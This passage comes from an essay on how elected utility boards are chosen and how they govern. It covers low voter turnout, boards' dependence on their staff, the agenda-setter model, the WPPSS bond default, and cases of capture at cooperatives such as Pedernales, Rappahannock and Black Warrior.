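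The president sets the agenda, so Dobson can influence which proposals reach a vote, but the clean energy directors can outvote the others on those proposals. Their 8–6 majority may be narrower in practice because the president also appears to vote. SRP's 2025 rate increase passed by 10 votes to 5, one more vote than the fourteen directors could cast. The business-backed side also kept its majority on the board of SRP's separate water association. In area 4, Leslie Williams lost the power board seat but won the water board seat, according to SRP (2026).

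Even in this election, which had the highest turnout SRP has ever recorded, 11 of the 22 seats were uncontested. Two of the seven seats on the power board had only one candidate. On the district's council, which amends bylaws and approves bond issues, nine of the fifteen seats were uncontested because three people ran for three places in each of three areas.

#### How many could have voted

Turnout rose from about 1 percent to between 5 and 7 percent. SRP had earlier counted 650,224 property owners who could vote in the district's election if they were also registered to vote in Arizona. Not Our Water's copy of the 2026 voter file has 666,183 records. Dividing SRP's 36,000 ballots by that number gives 5.4 percent. The site's own counts of returned ballots add up to about 43,900, or 6.6 percent, and the site doesn't explain the difference. Arizona Capitol Times reports that only around 40,000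 customers can vote, but that is close to the number who did.

People who owned more land voted at much higher rates. According to Not Our Water, 38 of the 73 people with more than ten acres (52 percent) returned a ballot, compared with 5.9 percent of those with less than a quarter of an acre. The site's counting problem affects these figures too, but it can't explain such a wide gap. Many people with that much land probably follow water and land policy as part of their work.

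### Higher stakes and national organizations

The argument that high stakes increase participation is that people paid attention once they had something to argue about. Electricity prices were rising, more data centers were being built, and the two slates offered different plans. Johnson thought it was probably the first election in her lifetime when energy would be among many voters' concerns. Turnout had also roughly doubled between 2016 and 2024, before Turning Point arrived, during what one candidate called a decade-long effort to elect clean energy supporters.

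Chuck Coughlin, a political consultant, gave Arizona Capitol Times another explanation: Turning Point made the election about itself and "became the turnout mechanism" for its opponents. Valorie Smith, a first-time SRP voter in Mesa, fits both accounts. She said in Mesa Legend's *SRP election saw high turnout, Turning Point loses majority* that she disliked Turning Point, thought it should stay out of utilities, and wanted a board in favor of sustainable energy. Johnson and Coughlin were giving informed impressions, and a survey of first-time voters could show which motive was more common.

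Both campaigns appealed to motives that had little to do with running a utility. Bowyer told Plautz that mobilizing voters in SRP's mostly Democratic territory could help Republicans that November, and told Axios that it would also help Turning Point organize for 2028. Casey Clowes, the clean energy candidate for vice president, urged people to "deliver a defeat to Turning Point" by voting. SRP's ballot lists no parties, and the parties did not run the campaigns, but voters could easily tell which slate each party's supporters preferred.

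SRP's spokeswoman, Jennifer Schuricht, welcomed the outside groups because they got people interested. Her point is fair, since 99 percent of owners used to ignore the election. But the groups' involvement may make a director's competence count for less. Paul Walker, an Arizona utility analyst, worried that Turning Point wanted SRP to build "what scores political points" instead of what made economic sense. Lindblom met someone who refused to support a candidate solely because Turning Point did.

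National groups also get involved in elections outside Arizona and in those held on regular election dates. In 2026 the Jane Fonda Climate PAC's *Help Put Climate Champions In Chrage of Omaha's Power Grid!* asked donors around the country to support two candidates for the Omaha board. A board with authority over frontier AI would probably attract such groups from its first election, because far more people outside its territory would care who won.

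SRP's experience suggests that higher stakes raise turnout but still leave it low. At least nine in ten eligible owners did not vote, despite a heavily funded campaign, hundreds of canvassers and national press coverage.

### Contentment or ignorance

Low turnout could mean that people are satisfied. If the lights stay on and the bill is reasonable, customers have little reason to study candidates for a utility board, and they can start voting if something goes wrong. On this view, directors behave well because they know customers could vote them out.

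Jan TenBruggencate, who chaired Kauai's cooperative board, was cautious about this explanation, telling ILSR that "it would be convenient to believe" that people don't vote because the board does a good job. They might also be frustrated, feel unqualified to judge, or see no difference between the candidates. Still, Kauai's record gives some support to the idea that satisfied customers don't vote, since interest and turnout there rose when electricity prices were too high or an issue was contentious.

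The San Joaquin Valley is much harder to explain this way. Weiner describes families in Alpaugh driving 40 miles to buy water because their tap water contains arsenic, and residents of Lemon Cove paying monthly bills for water contaminated with nitrate. Both places are in Tulare County, where only 4 of 96 drinking-water seats had gone to the winner of a contested race. These residents had good reason to be dissatisfied. Some may not have known that they could run. Others may have thought it pointless, with some justification, because a new board would have faced the same bills as the old one. In nearby Lanare, the community won a grant for an arsenic treatment plant but then could not afford to operate it, so the plant stood unused for a decade.

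Many cooperative members seem not to know that they are members, according to ILSR. *Re-Member-ing the Electric Cooperative* (Farrell, Grimley and Stumo-Langer, 2016) mentions an Ohio cooperative that collected 2,246 comments from its members against a proposed federal rule on carbon emissions, more than twice the number who usually voted for its board. Those members were willing to take part when the utility asked them directly. Inconvenience also affects turnout. Kauai's cooperative lets members vote by phone, internet or mail and posts campaign videos from every candidate. This may help explain its high turnout, although it is also small and remote, like other cooperatives where many people vote.

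Better evidence would start with a survey of people who did not vote, asking whether they knew that the board existed, that an election was under way and that they were eligible. Someone who knew all three and was happy with the service could reasonably count as content. Researchers should check the answers against the voting records, because on Kauai more members said they had voted than actually had.

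A utility could also run an experiment, mailing ballots to a random half of its eligible voters and requiring the rest to request one. If turnout were much higher in the first group, contentment could not be the main reason others didn't vote. The utility could then compare how the two groups voted, since low turnout does less harm if nonvoters want the same things as voters.

Researchers could also track turnout after a problem that customers can't easily see. Customers notice a price increase on their monthly bills, but rising debt or a neglected water main may go unnoticed for years, and voters who don't know about it won't press the board to fix it.

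SRP's next regular election, due in April 2028, will be a simpler test of why people didn't vote in earlier years. If most first-time voters from 2026 vote again without a large outside campaign, many of the earlier non-voters were probably unaware of the election rather than satisfied with its results.

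## What the board decides and how far it depends on its staff

An elected utility board usually has the final say on the budget, prices and large contracts. But its members typically meet once a month, while the general manager they hire runs the utility every day with a full-time staff. How much voters gain from electing the board therefore depends partly on whether its members can judge, change or reject the staff's plans.

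### Formal powers

Buttel asked utilities who gives final approval for eight kinds of decisions. The table shows how often the board does at the 32 utilities with elected boards and the 79 with appointed boards.

| Decision | Elected board | Appointed board |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approving the budget | 88% | 77% |
| Setting retail electricity rates | 84% | 73% |
| Approving contracts to buy power | 75% | 75% |
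| Issuing long-term bonds | 72% | 44% |
| Setting salaries of key officials | 50% | 62% |
| Taking property by eminent domain | 45% | 51% |
| Making financial investments | 35% | 57% |
| Hiring and dismissing personnel | 3% | 14% |

Each elected board accounts for about 3 percentage points, so the gap on rates amounts to three or four utilities and could easily be chance. The gap on bonds is more convincing, and the obvious cause is that a city council that appoints a utility board often keeps control of borrowing.

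The 3 percent figure for personnel comes from a single small utility. Elected boards still have some power over employees, because they choose the chief executive who is in charge of them. Steve VanderMeer writes in the American Public Power Association's 2020 handbook for board members, included in Salt River Project's *Board Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026), that at most utilities the chief executive is the only employee the board directly controls.

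Among larger utilities, elected boards seem to leave more decisions to the general manager than appointed boards do. At the 20 utilities with an elected board and annual revenue of at least $10 million, the general manager makes the final decision on key officials' salaries at 55 percent, on investments at 50 percent and on power contracts at 20 percent. The figures for the 55 larger utilities with appointed boards are 35, 36 and 7 percent. These samples are also small, but they don't support the idea that elected members interfere more in management.

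Voters make a few decisions directly. Selling the utility requires a referendum at 72 percent of utilities with elected boards and 77 percent of those with appointed boards, compared with 41 percent of those run by a city council. One in five elected boards also needs voters' approval to issue revenue bonds, which a utility repays from what it charges customers.

### Time, pay and training

Elected and appointed boards both have a median of 12 meetings a year. According to VanderMeer, a typical meeting lasts about 90 minutes, so a board meets for roughly 18 hours a year to govern a business that can have billions of dollars in equipment and debt. Members also have to read a packet of papers before each meeting, usually while managing a job and a family.

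Roughly four in five boards, whether elected or appointed, pay their members. According to Buttel, the median payment is $475 per meeting on elected boards and $122.50 on appointed ones, so a typical paid member of an elected board earns about $5,700 a year. Members of elected boards are also more likely to qualify for the utility's medical plan (43 percent, compared with 11 percent). Some of this difference is probably due to size, since larger utilities pay more and few of the smallest have elected boards.

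Fifty-six percent of utilities give new members an orientation, whether the board is elected or appointed. In 60 percent of cases, the general manager or utility or city staff provide it, so many new members learn about the utility from the people they are supposed to supervise. Seventy percent of all the governing bodies in the survey set aside no time for further training. Among those that do, elected boards spend a median of 22 hours a year on it and appointed boards spend 9, but only ten elected boards supplied a figure.

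SRP's rules can add to this dependence. Under a 2012 resolution, directors who want information from employees should go mainly through SRP's president, and otherwise through the general manager and senior staff. The rule is sensible, since fourteen directors could easily give employees conflicting instructions, but it leaves a director who doubts the managers' account with few other people inside the utility to ask. VanderMeer recommends open communication between board and staff, but reports that at least one chief executive resigned because the two kept bypassing the reporting lines.

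### How staff can steer a board

A general manager can influence a board without breaking any rule. At most utilities, the manager and the board's chair draft the agenda several days before the meeting, and the staff write the papers that explain each item. Members may spend their limited time on whatever they understand best. More than one chief executive told VanderMeer that their board spent twice as long debating a new utility vehicle as approving power contracts worth millions of dollars.

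In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analyzed how much an official can gain by controlling proposals in referendums on public spending. The official, whom they called the agenda setter, might be a school superintendent who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law has already fixed, such as last year's budget or zero. Voters will accept more spending than they want if the fallback is bad enough.

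The same reasoning applies to a utility board voting on a staff plan. Suppose a board wants to add 500 megawatts (MW) of generating capacity, and only 200 MW will go ahead if it rejects the staff's plan. Call the board's ideal *x* and the fallback *q*. Also suppose that members dislike having 100 MW too much exactly as much as having 100 MW too little. They will accept a plan of size *p* if it is no further from their ideal than the fallback is:

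*p* − *x* ≤ *x* − *q*, so *p* ≤ 2*x* − *q*

Here the limit is 2 × 500 − 200 = 800 MW. The fallback is 300 MW below the amount the board wants, so staff can get approval for a plan up to 300 MW above that amount. If members disagree about the ideal amount, *x* is the median member's preference, because that member's vote decides whether there is a majority.

| Capacity if the board rejects the plan | Largest plan the board will accept |
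|---:|---:|
| 0 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 200 MW | 800 MW |
| 400 MW | 600 MW |
| 500 MW | 500 MW |

The worse the fallback, the more the staff can get. When the fallback already matches what the board wants, they can get nothing extra.

This result depends on strong assumptions. Only the staff can make a proposal, and the board cannot amend it and votes only once. The staff want as much capacity as possible and know exactly what the members will accept, while the members know what will happen if they reject the proposal. The formula also depends on the symmetric preferences described above, though Romer and Rosenthal's general finding about bad fallbacks does not. Rosenthal (2012) acknowledged in *The Setter Model* that the model imposes "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

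Real boards can avoid some of these conditions. They can amend a plan, ask for several sizes of plan with a price for each, hire an outside engineer or replace the manager. Staff may also want the same thing as the board, and those who want more may have unselfish reasons. Romer and Rosenthal expected many agenda setters to sincerely believe that the service they ran deserved more money.

Evidence from Oregon's schools supports the model's main prediction. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its budget often fell back to very low or zero local funding. From 1987, the state guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that the guarantee sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. A utility board could protect itself similarly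 by asking staff to prepare an acceptable smaller plan before it votes on a big one.

Staff also usually tell the board what the fallback is, which gives them an advantage that the basic model leaves out. If they persuade members that rejection would leave only 100 MW when it would really leave 200, the largest plan the board will accept rises from 800 to 900 MW. The same would apply to a public data center if its engineers offered the board a single plan for buying chips and warned of what would happen without it.

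Staff can also influence a decision by choosing the assumptions it starts from. In June 2026, two months after the clean energy slate won a majority on the power district's board, SRP's managers and lawyers prepared a presentation on possible changes to the utility's governance, including its acreage voting. According to Salt River Project, they assumed, among other things, that any recommendation would need approval from the boards and councils of both the power district and the separate water association. The business-backed side still had a majority on the association's board, so under this assumption it could block a change. There may be good reasons for the assumption, since contracts and statutes tie the two organizations together, but directors who favored a change would want to know whether the law required all four approvals.

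Board members would probably have to ask SRP's own lawyers. SRP employs 21, who represent the organization as a whole. For the same meeting, they advised that the board generally has no reason to hire a separate lawyer, except in a few situations, such as a legal claim between the board and management.

### The Washington Public Power Supply System

The most expensive failure involving elected utility boards began with a forecast that the Pacific Northwest would run out of electricity. In the 1960s most of the region's power came from dams, and the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sold much of it, expected to run short of sites for new dams. In 1966 its administrator warned utilities that the region would need to add at least 1,000 MW of coal or nuclear capacity every year from 1975. Two years later Bonneville and its customers announced a program that included 20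 nuclear plants, according to a history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body.

The demand forecasts were partly circular. Many small utilities had no forecasters, so Bonneville estimated their future demand. The utilities reported those estimates to an industry committee, which added them up and sent the total back to Bonneville. Forecasters mostly assumed that demand would keep rising as fast as it had in the previous two or three years, even if prices went up. The committee's forecasts in the 1970s were too high by 600 to 1,600 MW a year, or roughly the output of half to one and a half nuclear plants.

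The Washington Public Power Supply System set out to build the plants. Seventeen of the state's public utilities had formed it in 1957, and its directors came from its member utilities, so voters who elected a public utility district's commissioners were at least one step away from the board in charge of construction. In 1965, when its managing director, Owen Hurd, declared nuclear power the resource of the future, the Supply System had completed one 27.5 MW hydroelectric project and was still building an 800 MW generating station at a government reactor. It later started building five nuclear plants, the first of which was to produce 1,100 MW.

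Bonneville took on the financial risk of plants 1, 2 and 3 through an arrangement called net billing. For example, a utility that owed $15,000 a month for its share of a plant and $20,000 to Bonneville for power would pay the Supply System $15,000 and Bonneville only the remaining $5,000. Bonneville recovered the plant's cost through the prices it charged all its customers. New federal tax rules in 1972 prevented Bonneville from using this method for further plants, so the utilities that wanted plants 4 and 5 had to bear the risk themselves.

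Many utilities balked at this, according to the magazine *Financial History*. Their suppliers and advisers pressed them to sign. In 1973 the manager of the Public Power Council, which represented the region's public utilities, said that utilities that stayed out might be unable to meet growing demand. Bonneville's administrator, Donald Hodel, wrote to utilities in 1974 telling them to join immediately if they would need more power in the mid-1980s. In June 1976 he gave them formal notice that Bonneville might not be able to supply that power. *Washington Public Power Supply System Debacle*, by the small island cooperative OPALCO, describes the 88 utilities that eventually signed as "pressured".

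This was close to a take-it-or-leave-it offer with a frightening fallback, although the pressure came from a federal supplier and an industry council rather than the utilities' own staff. The local boards also had their own motives. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council cites a reporter, Howard Gleckman, who found that some wanted to own large power plants and depend less on Bonneville, while others feared losing customers to investor-owned utilities. Their consulting engineers, using figures from the Supply System, had told them the plants made economic sense.

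The contracts were "take or pay", which meant each utility had to pay its share even if the plants were never finished. This protected the investors who bought the Supply System's bonds, at least on paper, and left the utilities' customers with the risk of failure.

Plants 4 and 5 were originally estimated to cost $2.25 billion together. After the last bond sale in March 1981, the estimate was almost $12 billion, according to the *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions in Washington* (1988) by the SEC, the federal securities regulator. By then the Supply System had sold bonds worth the full original estimate, but plant 4 was only 16 percent complete and plant 5 only 11 percent.

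The Supply System kept its budgets "tight but attainable" for fear that contractors and staff would spend whatever a larger budget allowed. The SEC's staff concluded that this practice tended to understate the likely costs. Analyses in late 1977 and early 1978 found little chance of building the five plants within their budgets. In 1979, under Bonneville's influence, the Supply System raised the budgets to a level it thought it had a 50 percent chance of meeting, but further cost increases soon made the new budgets obsolete.

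The Supply System stopped work on the two plants in 1981 and canceled them in January 1982, but its 88 participants still owed the money. OPALCO estimated its share at $45 million over thirty years, enough to raise its members' rates by 60 percent for electricity they would never receive. In April 1983 officials reached a tentative rescue agreement, but the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983) described final approval as unlikely.

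On June 15, 1983, Washington's supreme court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the authority to sign the contracts, which committed them to pay for plants that they would not own and might never receive power from. The ruling covered utilities responsible for more than 68 percent of the Supply System's share of the cost, and later decisions released the rest. The Supply System could no longer make its bond payments, which Time's *A $2.25 billion default looms* put at $15.6 million a month, and it defaulted on all $2.25 billion, the largest municipal bond default in history.

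The legal problem was partly foreseen. For earlier projects, the Supply System's lawyers had asked courts or the legislature to settle doubts about the utilities' authority, but the SEC found that they did not do so for plants 4 and 5. Elected commissioners could have asked why nobody was seeking a ruling this time, even though they could hardly have been expected to find the flaw themselves.

Investors bore much of the loss on plants 4 and 5. The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS* reports that they eventually recovered about 10 cents on the dollar. Washington Public Power Supply System's *1985 Annual Report* records that the courts upheld the net-billing contracts for the first three plants. Bonneville therefore kept paying for all three at its customers' expense, although only plant 2 ever operated. The Supply System, now called Energy Northwest, still supplies electricity (Martorelli, 2022).

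### An industry-wide mistake

Part-time commissioners' poor understanding of nuclear power probably doesn't fully explain the default, because investor-owned utilities, with professional managers and directors who answered to shareholders, made much the same investments. In the Northwest they planned nuclear plants of their own, took 30 percent of plant 3's output and owned a tenth of plant 5. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council reports that developers elsewhere in the country had canceled 14 proposed nuclear plants by 1974 and 26 by 1976.

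Some private companies carried on with nuclear projects for much longer. Public Service Company of New Hampshire filed for bankruptcy in 1988 because of its spending on the Seabrook plant. A private utility on Long Island spent billions of dollars building the Shoreham plant but never operated it commercially. Utilities commonly overestimated demand and underestimated construction costs, whoever chose their boards.

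The cancellations can also be read less favorably to the Northwest's public utilities. By the time they committed themselves to plants 4 and 5, other developers were already abandoning similar projects, and plant 2 was over budget. A board that asked why might have waited. The examples here are too few to show that elected boards were worse at this than private ones, which would require comparing how many utilities of each kind committed to nuclear plants, how soon they withdrew and how much they lost. The examples do suggest that the local boards' main problem was having effectively one source of advice. Bonneville, the industry committee and the consulting engineers all relied on related figures, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

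### A board that stopped asking questions

The board of the Pedernales Electric Cooperative in Texas barely took part in decisions, whereas the boards in Washington State at least had to be persuaded. Bennie Fuelberg was general manager of Pedernales, now the country's largest electric cooperative with more than 375,000 customers, for over thirty years. According to *Grassroots Democracies?*, he made the important decisions and relied on the board to go along. The paper also reports that the board's president, W.W. "Bud" Burnett, whom Pedernales had paid $1 million since 2001, admitted in 2007 that he knew little about the cooperative's business.

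Fuelberg received $1.4 million in 2007 alone and traveled first class at the cooperative's expense. Pedernales bought a software company to produce its bills, although most cooperatives in its position would have bought the service from a supplier, and the company lost money. Pedernales also held hundreds of millions of dollars in surplus that it had never returned to its members. Employees who noticed problems kept quiet because they feared Fuelberg's temper.

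Newspaper reports and lawsuits exposed all this in 2007, but every director up for reelection that summer won, helped by rules that let a board-appointed committee decide who could run. Fuelberg and Burnett agreed to leave only after criminal investigators and state legislators became involved. Courts later convicted Fuelberg and the cooperative's lawyer of fraud, though appeals reduced Fuelberg's sentence and overturned part of the lawyer's conviction. The new manager, Juan Garza, came from Austin's city-owned utility. He and the board opened meetings to the public and lowered rates.

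The agenda-setter model doesn't describe Pedernales very well. In the model, board members compare each proposal with what they want, so the manager has to stay within what they will accept. At Pedernales, the manager faced hardly any limit because the directors did not pay enough attention to have a view. Open-meetings and public-records laws like those for public districts might also have exposed the problem sooner.

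A board appointed by a mayor can fail in similar ways. In 2018, the board of JEA, the city utility in Jacksonville, Florida, chose as chief executive Aaron Zahn, who had no experience in the power industry. While secretly preparing to sell JEA, Zahn warned that falling demand had put it in a "death spiral", which contradicted what the utility was saying internally and to regulators. The agenda-setter model would predict that a manager who wanted a sale would make the fallback look disastrous. The board approved a bonus plan that would have paid executives millions of dollars if the sale went through. The city council investigated, the sale collapsed and the board fired Zahn.

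### Rancho Seco and written goals

The 1989 referendum that closed Sacramento's Rancho Seco nuclear plant is some evidence that people without technical training can decide a major technical question. Voters judged the plant mainly by its cost and performance, which they could see. Deciding whether the reactor was safe, or whether to build it in the first place, would have been much harder.

Rancho Seco is weaker evidence that elected boards control their staff, since community groups had to campaign against the board to close the plant. They succeeded because a referendum let people outside the utility put closure to a vote. In the model's terms, the board and its managers lost their monopoly over proposals.

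The utility recovered from losing its largest power plant. In 1990 its board hired S. David Freeman, a former chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, as general manager. The utility replaced the reactor's output with purchased power, gas plants and programs that helped customers use less electricity. It has since set a goal to stop using fossil fuels by 2030, fifteen years before California's target for the power sector. The vote probably did not cause all of this, since a different manager might have handled the closure badly.

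Sacramento's board now works through written policies. Some, which it calls strategic directions, set goals for matters such as rates, reliability and the environment, and the general manager decides how to meet them. This approach, known as policy governance, comes from the management writer John Carver. In VanderMeer's summary, the board should concentrate on ends and give the chief executive wide freedom over means.

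The Omaha Public Power District works in a similar way. In 2019 its board amended its written directive on the environment to set a goal of net-zero carbon emissions by 2050. The utility then published a study of four ways to eliminate fossil fuels, the most aggressive of which would reach zero carbon by 2035. According to *Grassroots Democracies?*, customers can comment on the directives, so they have a chance to influence the goals before staff propose a particular power plant.

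Written goals make it harder for staff to steer a board in the way Romer and Rosenthal described. If a board has stated that it wants about 500 MW at a certain price, a manager who proposes 800 MW has to explain the difference. Asking staff for four options helps even more, since members can reject one without ending up at the fallback. Goals also let voters check whether emissions fell or rates stayed within the target, even if they can't evaluate a turbine contract.

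VanderMeer admits that the line between ends and means is not always clear. Choosing between a gas plant and a solar farm looks like a question of means, but it affects a utility's prices and emissions for decades, and voters may care about it more than about any general goal. A board that leaves it entirely to the manager could be giving up its most important decision. The board also still depends on staff to report whether the utility is meeting its goals. Policy governance would not have saved the Supply System if the board had asked for enough electricity at a reasonable price and then accepted the same forecasts and cost estimates.

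### Commitments that a new board inherits

Earlier boards may have already decided much of what members campaigned on, even when those members are well informed and agree with each other. Power plants last for decades and utilities usually borrow to build them, so lenders want guarantees that remain binding after the next election.

One such guarantee is a bond covenant, a promise that the utility makes to the people who buy its bonds. A common covenant requires prices high enough to cover debt payments with a margin. Suppose a utility owes $40 million a year on its bonds and has promised to earn at least 1.25 times that amount, or $50 million, after operating costs. If it now earns $55 million, a new board can cut customers' total bills by only $5 million a year without breaking the covenant or reducing costs, even if its members promised voters a larger cut.

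Bond rating agencies also limit boards, though less formally. VanderMeer writes that they consider how much politics influences a utility's decisions and how quickly its board is willing to raise rates. A lower rating generally makes borrowing more expensive, which discourages boards from postponing a necessary rate increase until after an election. But lenders may then also count responsiveness to voters as a risk.

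Some commitments are much older than any current bond. Contracts from 1937 and 1949 require SRP's power district to support the water association financially. The utility's goal for 2035 is to cover 60 percent of the cost of running and maintaining its irrigation system with electricity income, using no more than 2.5 percent of that income. The majority elected in 2026 can't simply end the subsidy, though it can argue about the percentages.

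Supply contracts can restrict a board even more. NineStar Connect, a cooperative in Indiana, must buy 95 percent of its electricity from a larger cooperative, Wabash Valley Power Alliance, until 2060. In 2021 NineStar introduced early and online voting, turnout rose to three times its previous peak, and four new members joined the board. The new board members can do little about where most of the cooperative's power comes from, even if another supplier becomes cheaper or cleaner. *Grassroots Democracies?* describes NineStar as one of the better-run cooperatives, so the restriction is not the result of a weak board.

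These contracts began as security for loans. The Rural Electrification Administration, the federal agency that financed rural power, wanted to be sure that large cooperatives could sell enough electricity to repay their loans for power plants. It therefore required each cooperative's local members to buy most or all of their power from it. Without that guarantee, some of the plants might never have gotten financing. Appointed boards accept similar terms. Chattanooga's utility, for example, buys most of its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority, which lets it generate only 5 percent of what it needs.

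Local boards have representatives on the larger cooperatives' boards, but those representatives may have little influence. Great River Energy, which supplies 28 cooperatives in Minnesota, announced in 2020 that it would close Coal Creek, a money-losing coal plant in North Dakota, and replace its output with wind power. After politicians and residents in North Dakota objected, Great River agreed to sell the plant to a company that would keep it open, and to buy electricity from it. Great River's managers asked the member cooperatives to approve the deal but released little information to the public.

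Twenty-seven of the 28 member boards approved the sale. The board of Connexus, the largest member, voted unanimously against it and complained that the deal would neither save its members as much as it had expected nor cut emissions. The other boards may have thought the sale was a good compromise, or may have deferred to Great River's managers on a complicated transaction. Either way, Connexus's members would get some of their power through a deal that all their elected directors had opposed.

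A utility can sometimes pay to leave its supplier. Delta-Montrose Electric Association in Colorado and Kit Carson Electric Cooperative in New Mexico both left Tri-State because they wanted cheaper power and more of it from renewable sources. Delta-Montrose's exit agreement cost $62.5 million. Customers in the Northwest have no such exit and will be paying until 2044 for nuclear plants that the Supply System never finished.

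## How insiders and organized interests gain control

Some boards have served the interests of their own board members, or of one group of customers with much more at stake than the rest, instead of serving all their customers. This is known as capture, and low turnout makes it easier. It differs from heavy reliance on staff, since a board that relies on its staff may still be trying to serve all its customers.

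Suppose 200 farms want a discount on irrigation water that would cost the utility $2 million a year. The board would recover the money from 100,000 households. Each farm would gain $10,000 a year, while each household would pay $20 more and might never learn why. Suppose also that each household has one eligible voter and each farm can bring ten people to the polls, counting relatives and employees.

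| Household turnout | Household votes | Farm votes | Farms' share of the vote |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50,000 | 2,000 | 4% |
| 3% | 3,000 | 2,000 | 40% |

At 3 percent turnout, the farms can win without cheating because they need only about 500 household votes. The households could easily defeat the discount if they voted, but saving $20 a year is hardly worth an evening studying water prices.

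### Do special districts tax and spend more?

In *Imperfect Union* (2009), the political scientist Christopher Berry applies this reasoning to special districts in general. He points out that dozens of local officials may represent the same resident, who can't follow them all, so groups that care about one function gain unusual influence over the body that performs it. His *Piling On* (2008) cites Terry Moe's finding that members of teachers' unions were two to seven times more likely than other registered voters to vote in California school district elections.

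Special districts also overlap, so a homeowner may pay taxes to a school district, a water district and a fire district as well as a city and a county. Berry compares the result to overfishing, where each boat keeps its whole catch but bears only part of the damage to the fish stock. Similarly, a district's supporters get most of the benefit of its spending while every taxpayer in the area shares the cost, so no district has much reason to worry about the total tax bill.

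The theory assumes only that officials want to be reelected and therefore try to please the people who vote, not that they have bad motives. It also includes a limit, because ordinary voters have more reason to take part as a district spends more.

Berry tested the theory on U.S. counties, of which there are about 3,000. Taxes and spending were higher where more taxing jurisdictions overlapped, even after he accounted for the services local governments provided, demand for those services, and the county's state. His estimates of this "overlap effect" ranged from 5 to 25 percent of local revenue, and he summarized it as about 10 percent. Berry also looked for evidence of the reverse explanation, that places wanting more public spending created more districts, and found none.

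Higher spending isn't necessarily waste, since some residents may have been paying for better services. A list of the services a county provides doesn't show how good they are. The effect of overlapping districts also seems to depend on what researchers measure. Research published by LSE (2019) found only a small effect on the number of public employees, but an effect on revenue of up to 10 percent. *Imperfect Union* reports that counties with strong party organizations largely avoid the problem, apparently because the parties coordinate officials who would otherwise act separately.

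In *Special-Purpose Governments* (2025), legal scholars Conor Clarke and Henry Hansmann see an advantage in the narrowness that worries Berry. They argue that organizations make decisions more easily when their members want the same thing, which is why farm cooperatives tend to handle a single crop. A district that provides one service to similar customers may benefit in the same way. The argument is less convincing for a utility that serves both farms and households, because one group can gain by shifting costs to the other.

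Berry's estimates also don't apply directly to electricity or water bills. He studied only districts that levy taxes, whereas many utilities get most of their money from customers and don't draw on a shared tax base. The part of the theory about who votes still applies to these utilities.

### Proxies at Rappahannock

Electric cooperatives are private, but they provide some of the clearest examples of a board controlling its own elections. In August 2021, five candidates ran for a board seat at Rappahannock Electric Cooperative in Virginia, which has more than 170,000 members. According to *Grassroots Democracies?*, 3,613 members voted for Roddy Mitchell, a local businessman, more than twice as many as voted for any other candidate. But the board gave the 6,049 proxy votes it controlled to Eric Paulson, who won. *Grassroots Democracies?* ranks Paulson third among members, while Heald's *You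 Call That Democracy?* and Virginia Places' *Rappahannock Electric Cooperative* rank him fourth.

Rappahannock Electric Cooperative's *2026 Director Elections Nomination Packet* (2026) includes a sample proxy form from the previous year, which members use to let someone else vote on their behalf. A member signs the form and then names either the board or another person as proxy. If the member names no one, the board gets the vote. Choosing a candidate is a separate, optional step. Returning the form also enters the member in a prize draw, so someone who signs only to enter the draw and leaves the rest blank is effectively voting for whomever the board prefers.

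Rappahannock Electric Cooperative announced in *REC Member-Owners Elect 3 Board Members at Annual Meeting* (2021) that members had "selected three of their peers" and that more than 16,000 people had taken part. The board's 6,049 votes equaled more than a third of the number of participants.

The form states what happens to a blank proxy, and some members may be glad to let the board decide. But directors have an interest in who joins the board and in their own reelection. Seth Heald, a member and retired Justice Department lawyer who co-founded a campaign to reform the cooperative, writes that for at least twelve years no candidate had won without the board's votes. He also notes that a task force of the cooperatives' national association recommended against using such votes to swing elections.

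A candidate needs only 25 members' signatures to get on the Rappahannock ballot, but two of the three contests on the sample form listed only the incumbent. Potential challengers may well have realized that they could win the vote among members and still lose the election.

The neighboring Shenandoah Valley Electric Cooperative let members vote directly, but its board gave incumbents a smaller advantage. According to Heald, the board changed the bylaws at a closed meeting in 2021 so that an incumbent who tied with a challenger would keep the seat for a year.

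### Quorums at Black Warrior

Black Warrior Electric Cooperative in Alabama, with about 26,000 members, went more than 60 years without a board election. Its rules required a quorum of 5 percent of members at the annual meeting to hold an election. If too few people came, the board reappointed itself and chose successors for anyone who retired.

In April 2016 the cooperative needed 1,276 people for a quorum, and it held the meeting on a Friday morning, when many members were at work. Its lawyer announced that too few had come and called the gathering "informal". When members sued, the general manager admitted under oath that no annual meeting had reached a quorum since 1950 and that members had elected none of the directors then serving.

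At Black Warrior, the quorum rule kept incumbents in power whenever too few members attended, although a quorum is meant to prevent a handful of people from making decisions for everyone else. The incumbents also set the meeting time and had little reason to make it convenient.

Low attendance kept other boards in power across the South. *A Question of Power* (Leifermann and Wehner, 1996) describes a 1983 campaign to win board elections at 21 cooperatives, including Black Warrior, in areas with large Black populations and high poverty. At an earlier meeting of Twin Counties, a Mississippi cooperative, nine members were present and the manager used 270 valid proxies to reelect the board. When reformers brought about 200 supporters to a later meeting, the incumbents brought almost 300 and many proxies, and won 1,909 votes to 189.

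When challengers came to a 1983 meeting of Delta Electric Power Association, another Mississippi cooperative, the directors walked out. Two months later, they reelected themselves with almost nobody else present. The cooperative's manager called low attendance "a vote of confidence in the board". Customer satisfaction could explain the low attendance, but it doesn't explain why the directors walked out when challengers came.

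### Nominations and pay at Tri-County

The board of Tri-County Electric Cooperative in South Carolina controlled who could run. A nominating committee approved candidates, and in 2017 six of its nine members were close relatives of board members.

Tri-County's directors also set their own pay. They received a fee for each day of cooperative business, so they could earn more by scheduling more meetings and trips. One director claimed to have worked on February 30. Most directors received at least $45,000 in 2016, and the chair, Heath Hill, received $79,000, for part-time work at a cooperative with about 18,000 meters. The much larger state-owned utility that supplies many of South Carolina's cooperatives paid its board members $10,000 that year.

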